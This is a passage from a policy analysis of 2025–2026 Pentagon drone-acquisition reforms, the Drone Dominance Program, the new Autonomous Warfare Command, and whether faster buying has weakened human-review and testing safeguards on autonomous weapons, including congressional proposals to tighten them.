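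Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops don't go into battle without equipment. He said an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today is "infinitely better" than an unachievable perfect one that engineers test forever.

That is true as he put it, because he compared something with nothing. But the choice is usually between a weapon that meets 85 percent of its requirements now and one that meets 95 percent in a year or two. Which 15 percent is missing also matters. A drone that flies 8 kilometers when the Army asked for 10 is still useful, but a munition that sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank may not be, even if it meets every other requirement. PBS reported that some experts worried the changes would reduce transparency and leave troops with systems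 that don't work as expected.

Hegseth called testing essential at certain stages but objected to "testing for the sake of testing". He also cited Robert Gates's armored trucks, as Hicks and Sherman do, and argued that the Pentagon shouldn't need to bypass its own process to move that fast.

The November memos apply to all weapons and are not specifically about autonomy. Abolishing JCIDS did not end the senior review, which never depended on it.

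### What the Pentagon has bought

The largest test of the new approach is the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small one-way attack drones. Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, reported for the Pentagon's news service that the Pentagon would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 drones, through four competitions called Gauntlets. In the first, 12 companies would build 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and in the last, five companies would build 150,000 at $2,300 each. Even then, the United States would be buying far fewer than the millions of drones a year that Hegseth said its adversaries produce.

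Military operators flew the first competitors' drones at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted half of the winners' drones delivered within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. It had accepted its first batch by mid-June, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026).

By August 25, more than five months after the competition, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the program's public tracker, or about 60 percent. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that only three of the 11 companies had finished. The delivery total includes drones from three companies whose entire deliveries were still awaiting inspection. Neros delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and won an order for 2,000 more.

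Roblin thought the most likely cause of the delays was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. Russia and Ukraine build millions of similar drones a year from cheap Chinese parts, which US law bars the Pentagon from using. So the parts shortage was probably a bigger obstacle to Hegseth's plan than the red tape he had removed.

Program officials knew about the shortage when they designed the competition. They wanted large orders to push manufacturers to make more parts in the United States, even though this made the early deadlines harder to meet, as it had with Replicator.

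Drones performed better in the second competition. The qualifying trials included 49 companies and 79 types of drone, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Nineteen companies took part in the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties. All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of drones in the first competition had reached 10. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Officials say these drones are cheaper than the first group and rely more on American suppliers.

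*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) puts first-round orders at about 30,000 drones, more than the tracker showed in August. It gives the overall goal as more than 200,000 drones by 2027, of which the first two rounds would supply about 90,000. The third round should start in early 2027, and the fourth about six months after the third ends. If companies deliver at the pace of the first round, many of the fourth round's drones will arrive in 2028.

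The squad deadline is weeks away, and the delivery figures don't show whether the Pentagon will meet it. They list drones by manufacturer, not how many squads have them, and they leave out drones that the services buy through other programs. Hegseth also never said how many drones a squad needs. Each drone can be used for only one attack, so a squad that received two and used them in an exercise would have none left. With about 40 percent of the first order outstanding in late August, this program alone seems unlikely to equip every squad by the end of December.

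### One manager for uncrewed systems

DIU runs the drone competitions, but it has lost other work since Hicks left. Replicator went to another group in 2025. In his July memo, Hegseth also ordered DIU to hand the Blue List to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors, by January 1, 2026. The agency would check samples of approved products instead of inspecting every one.

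By March 2026 Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, held the job that Doug Beck had held under Hicks. The July memo lists West as its point of contact, and he has since become the most important official in Hegseth's drone effort.

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager reports to the deputy secretary and has authority over small and medium drones, robot boats and ground vehicles, defenses against drones, and software for autonomy and swarms. The portfolio excludes the biggest existing programs and the Navy's current medium-sized robot ship. DIU is the manager's main link to commercial companies.

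This partly addresses Muradian's warning about a mish-mash. Colonels can still buy small drones, but the manager sets common technical standards, directs budgets and can order the services' contracting offices to prioritize uncrewed systems.

The June memo also concerns autonomy much more directly than the July 2025 memo. The manager decides when programs in the portfolio may enter formal development, which must come after the directive's first round of senior review. The manager also sets safety standards, oversees operational tests, judges when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding. The manager is therefore responsible both for delivering systems quickly and for much of the judgment about whether they are ready. The Under Secretary for Policy still leads on the rules for autonomy but must coordinate changes with the manager. Other Pentagon offices must coordinate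 with the manager before they talk to Congress about these programs.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the manager's office, now under West, had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 robot boats and underwater vehicles. The large total mostly reflects how badly the troops needed protection from enemy drones.

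### A command that needs a law

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. He said the lesson from Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The command would connect buying equipment with fighting, so that troops, engineers and companies could improve the equipment together. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning powers like an armed service's to buy equipment and train people, among others. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services would also create new career paths for troops who specialize in autonomous systems.

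*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own branch of the command. The command's official mission is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities", which include remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. West took leave from DIU to lead the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In a November 30 memo, they set October 1, 2027, as the command's start date. They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7.

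A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, as Vincent reported in December. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". But he can delegate only powers he already has, so without a new law the command would probably start out smaller than the one he announced. A later secretary could also take those powers back.

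## Has faster buying weakened the checks on autonomous weapons?

Hegseth has loosened many of the rules for buying drones, but he did not repeal the 2023 directive on weapons that choose their own targets, and Congress has added some reporting duties to it. The checks have weakened more clearly through staff cuts, because Hegseth cut the office that tests weapons and the Pentagon shrank its center for protecting civilians. The White House has ordered a rewrite of the directive, but the Pentagon appears not to have published the result.

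### The directive outlasted the drone memo

Hegseth's July 2025 memo did not rescind the directive. A weapons board can approve a colonel's request to arm small drones, but drones that would choose their own targets still need the senior review.

The directive was still in force eleven months later. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, and a defense official cited it as current policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

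Congress has closed one gap in the directive, which lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review without telling lawmakers. The fiscal 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Earlier laws require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves or deploys. But the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice when it extends a waiver, which Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to fix.

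The public has much less information than the committees should have. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. It names Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that might eventually produce such a weapon. There is no public evidence that anyone has skipped the senior review, and there is hardly any evidence that a weapon has gone through it.

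### When overnight retraining breaks the rules

The July memo calls for software updates within hours and for engineers to retrain drones' models overnight. The Department of Defense directive requires developers to retest changed software, including changes made by machine learning, and to automate those tests where they can. It also requires another senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms or targets differ substantially from those officials approved. Whether overnight retraining breaks these rules depends on the weapon and the change.

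Updates to most of the drones Hegseth is buying are fairly easy to check. If a pilot picks every target, the drone doesn't need a senior review, so there is none to repeat after an update. Developers can also automate many of the tests for an update that steadies the drone in wind.

Suppose the officials have approved a munition that searches for one model of tank. Engineers retrain it every night on new photographs of that tank, including some that show it under camouflage nets. They have to test each new version, but the change probably isn't large enough to need another senior review. If they train the munition to attack trucks as well, it must go through both rounds of review again because it has new targets. An update could also turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon, for instance by training it to look for a different target when the radio link drops.

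Gradual change is harder to catch. After 60 small updates, the munition might recognize tanks quite differently from the version the officials approved, even if no single update looked important. The directive's baseline is the approved version, not the previous update, so someone has to track the total change.

Testing is the more likely source of conflict. The cybersecurity check that the memo requires before an update can find malicious code, but it won't show whether the new model mistakes tractors for tanks. Engineers could test for that by running the model on thousands of stored images. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

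A computer can run recognition tests on stored images overnight, much faster than a team can test real drones in flight. But stored images won't show how an enemy will try to fool the drone next week. The memo and the directive are compatible if units use automated recognition tests for small updates and slower field trials for large ones.

Officials acknowledged that some weapons and projects depart from the Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI", according to an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, covered in Eisner (2026). The GAO's survey included projects on target recognition. The guidelines are separate from the directive, so these departures don't show that anyone evaded the senior review.

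### Fewer people to do the checking

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational testing office, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

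Hegseth's argument has some merit, since the armed services run their own tests and a second office can duplicate their work. But the services also want their weapons to pass. Independent testing matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because their worst failures tend to happen in situations nobody planned for. The cuts leave fewer people to notice when a test was too easy, though they don't remove any test the directive requires.

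The Pentagon has also lost expertise on civilian harm. Its civilian-protection center has lost most of its employees and got rid of a database of records, though it has been building an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

### "Any lawful use"

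On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Basumallik and colleagues quote him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including declaring it a supply-chain risk. The dispute became a "messy legal battle", according to CNN, and Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic".

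The Pentagon has a good argument that commanders who answer to an elected government should decide how to fight, rather than a software company. But requiring only that use be "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons. The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions, CNN reports, but it does not explicitly limit where AI can be used in choosing and attacking targets. The more detailed rules are in the directive, which the Pentagon can revise or waive. Anthropic's safeguards would have applied even if the Pentagon had changed or waived those rules.

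Some contracts still mention limits. Google agreed in April to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose", but the contract also says the military should not use it in autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision, according to press reports summarized by Fudan University.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the directive every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but removed several layers of review before deployment. The paper speculates that the Pentagon might relax the directive for non-lethal and lower-risk uses while keeping it strict for lethal weapons.

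The deadline passed on September 3. Three months later, no new version appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, it must brief the defense committees within 30 days.

Reports of another secret change that summer concern a different document, the joint targeting doctrine, which is the military's guidance on finding and attacking targets. They trace back to a Bloomberg story of June 25, which said the Pentagon had approved a new version in April without publishing it. The new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026).

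A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves, as Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. This can be true even though the revised doctrine sounds like a license for autonomous attacks, because software might start the process by proposing a target while a person still decides whether to attack. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the doctrine changed the senior review.

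### Should the Pentagon rewrite it quickly?

Officials argue that delay leads to deaths. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat moves fast. Troops who lack a working interceptor are in danger today, whatever a later review might find. But this argument is stronger for weapons that defend bases than for those sent out to find and attack targets, and the 2023 directive already exempts many base-defense weapons from the senior review.

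The Pentagon also argues that people remain accountable. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The official added that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and cited the directive, which does not require this.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers a better version of this argument. It contends that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a person to approve every strike, but that commanders can still answer for decisions they make beforehand. They would choose a system whose abilities have been certified and limit its autonomy according to the risks in a defined area over a set time. A commander who sends a munition to hunt tanks in an empty valley for 20 minutes has exercised real judgment. But she relies on the certification, so her responsibility means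 less if the testing behind it was poor.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the text to adapt to new technology. He wasn't especially worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that might attack their own troops, but they may have less reason to notice errors that mostly harm other people or are too rare to show up in training. Horowitz also thought Congress could help by passing a law that defines the human role in decisions about force.

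Senator Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, argued against a rushed rewrite largely on military grounds. In his June 12 letter, he warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians. The host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the group that took over Replicator had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm.

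Gallego asked for answers by June 26. A week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told the same outlet that any policy on AI might be outdated in six months. Rounds's point supports reviewing the directive every year, as NSPM-11 requires, but not necessarily rewriting it in 90 days.

### Should the rules cover targeting software?

Some analysts think the directive's definitions miss the software that finds targets before anyone launches a weapon. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That error could have happened without AI, but it shows how a mistake made long before launch can lead to a deadly attack.

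CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes defining autonomous weapon systems to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs many of them. The paper also argues that Russia is already fielding autonomous weapons and learning from every attack, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It recommends that US forces experiment with autonomy in exercises now.

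The proposal's scope is unclear. Its definition, read literally, leaves out software that recommends targets for a person to approve, which is how the Pentagon describes its current tools. But the proposal is also meant to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

The recommendation tools may well need the most attention, because a person's approval can become a formality. Just Security notes that operators may defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, and that users of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026.

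Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planning with AI also loses a safeguard. In traditional planning, many specialists check one another's work, but nobody can easily see how an AI system arrived at its plan.

### Two plans in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to these tools. The bill covers AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Clark called this a "big change". The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping an attack, but the committee leaves most of the details to the department.

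The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the senior review itself into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own policy. The committee's plan, as Liang describes it, is much more detailed than the House's. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, with a fail-safe that restores manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch, but the ban wouldn't cover choosing nuclear targets.

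Democrats proposed the plan, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The plan does not oppose autonomous weapons, since the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The supervision requirement could be hard to meet where autonomy is most useful, when jamming cuts a munition's radio link and an operator can't watch it or call it off. The 2023 directive allows for this by requiring limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may attack. The Senate's language could rule out weapons that the directive permits if it requires a live link throughout the mission, but the change would be much smaller if a preset time limit counts as a way to stop the weapon.

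Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate plan also doesn't directly address the deputy secretary's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. The committee gives the operational testing office the job of ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, just as the Pentagon is asking to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

The House and Senate committees approved their versions in June 2026. Congress was apparently still working on the final bill in early December, so neither plan is law yet. The House plan would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy, so those rules might not appear until late 2027 or later.
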